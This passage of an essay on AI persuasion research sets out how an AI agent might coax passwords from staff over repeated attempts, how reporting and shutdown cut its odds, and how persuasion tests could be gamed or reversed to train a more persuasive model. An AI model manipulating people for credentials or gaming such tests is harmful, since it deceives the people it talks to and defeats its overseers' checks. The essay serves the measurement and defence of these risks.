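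The game suits alignment researchers and security specialists who study social engineering because it counts successes against people who are on their guard. An employee who isn't expecting deception might give away more. Ethicists would learn less from it because players have agreed to a game in which the other side may bluff, so a successful lie wrongs them much less than the same lie would wrong a bank customer.

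### Three numbers from the same data

Even a perfect trial would not give the three communities the same answer, because they need different numbers from it. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a new model that argues for a tax and, towards the end, asks for a password they have agreed to protect. Another 1,000 talk with a neutral version that also asks for the password. Support for the tax ends up 4 points higher in the first group than in the second, 6% of the new model's replies contain a manipulative cue, and ten people in the first group give away the password, compared with none in the second.

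Security specialists studying influence operations need the average effect multiplied by reach. If an operation uses this model to talk to 500,000 of a country's 50 million adults, it moves national opinion by 4 × 0.01, or 0.04 points. If a weaker model moves people by only 1 point but reaches 10 million of them, national opinion moves by 0.2 points, five times as much. The trial measures only the 4-point effect. Data on reach has to come from platforms or from observation of real operations, as with the Breakout Scale.

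Ethicists need to know how often manipulative acts occur and how they are distributed. If 1,000 conversations have ten replies each, a rate of 6% means that 600 replies contain a cue. Those could be one remark to each of 600 people, or ten to each of 60 people who had mentioned a bereavement. The second pattern is much more disturbing, but the overall percentage is the same in both cases.

Alignment researchers need the chance of at least one success, because an agent trying to obtain a password may need only one person to give way. A success rate of ten people in 1,000, or 1%, can be enough, even though it would look negligible beside most of the effects in this field. If the agent makes 200 independent attempts at that rate, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

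The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. The 1% might mean that everyone gives way one time in a hundred, or that one person in a hundred always gives way and the others never do. In the second case, 200 attempts on the same engineer have only a 1% chance of success, while one attempt on each of 200 engineers still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

It also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. If each refusal instead carried a 5% chance that the person reports it and the company shuts the agent down, the agent's chance of ever succeeding would fall from 87% to about 17%. Making it easy for staff to report odd requests could help more than making each employee slightly harder to fool.

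Rare successes are hard to measure. If none of the 300 participants in a trial gives way, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. To show with the usual 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, researchers would need about 11,700 participants and no successes. A trial large enough to measure an average shift in opinion may therefore be far too small to rule out the rare successes that concern an alignment researcher.

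### What the communities could share

A common definition would be the easiest place to start. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues called the existing definitions of AI persuasion unclear, and in September 2026 Simon complained that people still often confuse persuasion with manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking for four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increased its reward during training. For example, a video recommender may have an incentive to make its users' tastes more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep watching.

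Researchers could record these features separately and let each community decide which combination it calls manipulation. Alignment researchers would look first at incentives, and security specialists would look first at covertness and the sponsor's intent. Many ethicists would object to some cases with no measurable harm. But a transcript doesn't show what a developer rewarded in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* acknowledges that its features are hard to measure and recommends auditing alongside technical work.

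The communities could also agree on a protocol. A single trial can save every reply, ask participants for their opinions before and after, have them make a real choice as well as give a rating, and contact them again some months later. I would want two baselines, a neutral chatbot and a group that has no conversation. Two control groups make a trial more expensive, but they would let researchers compare results that currently lack a common baseline.

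Sharing data would matter even more. Hölbling and colleagues had to leave out four studies because they could not get basic statistics from their authors, a serious loss when only seven studies remained. None of those seven reported its effect in standard deviations, so the team had to calculate it. Sharing only averages would not be enough, because nobody can use an average to calculate the chance of at least one success or to find the 60 bereaved people.

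A single score would be a mistake because two of the three numbers depend on things outside the model. Reach depends on the operator and the platform, and the chance of at least one success depends on how many people an agent can approach and how quickly they report it. The same model could be an acceptable risk at a company where it talks to five trained engineers and a serious risk at one where it can email 20,000 staff.

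A single threshold has the same problem. The Shanghai team's 2025 proposal set a warning line at a success rate of 60%. Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it with human participants, but eight of ten models did with the simulated voter, as did all ten of the newer models in 2026. A regulator who adopted the line without specifying whether the listener should be human or simulated could use it to justify either alarm or complacency.

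### When the test becomes a training target

Developers can use a public test of persuasion to measure how persuasive a model is, but they can also train models to score higher on it. The British researchers used data from their own trials to train a reward model that picked out persuasive replies. Anyone with enough transcripts and before-and-after ratings could try the same, and these are the data that the three communities would gain most from sharing.

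Simulated voters may be the easiest to misuse, since they can be used endlessly and cost almost nothing. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for resisting persuasion, but somebody else could reverse the reward and train the persuader. That model might learn to exploit the quirks of one simulated voter, given how poorly GPT-4o's success with o4-mini carried over to people. But a developer could do most of the training in simulation, then use a small human trial to pick the version that also works on people.

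A well-meaning developer could spoil the test too, by training a model to score well on a public list of manipulative cues. The model might stop appealing to guilt and start leaving out inconvenient facts, a tactic the list doesn't cover, so its score would improve without users being any better off.

One compromise would be to publish the definitions, the protocol and the overall results, and let only vetted researchers see the transcripts and individual ratings. Outsiders could then repeat a trial but not reanalyse the original data. A government institute seems a better keeper of the restricted data than a developer, because it does not sell a chatbot. An existing forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could agree on the details. According to AISI, it met in Seoul in 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations.
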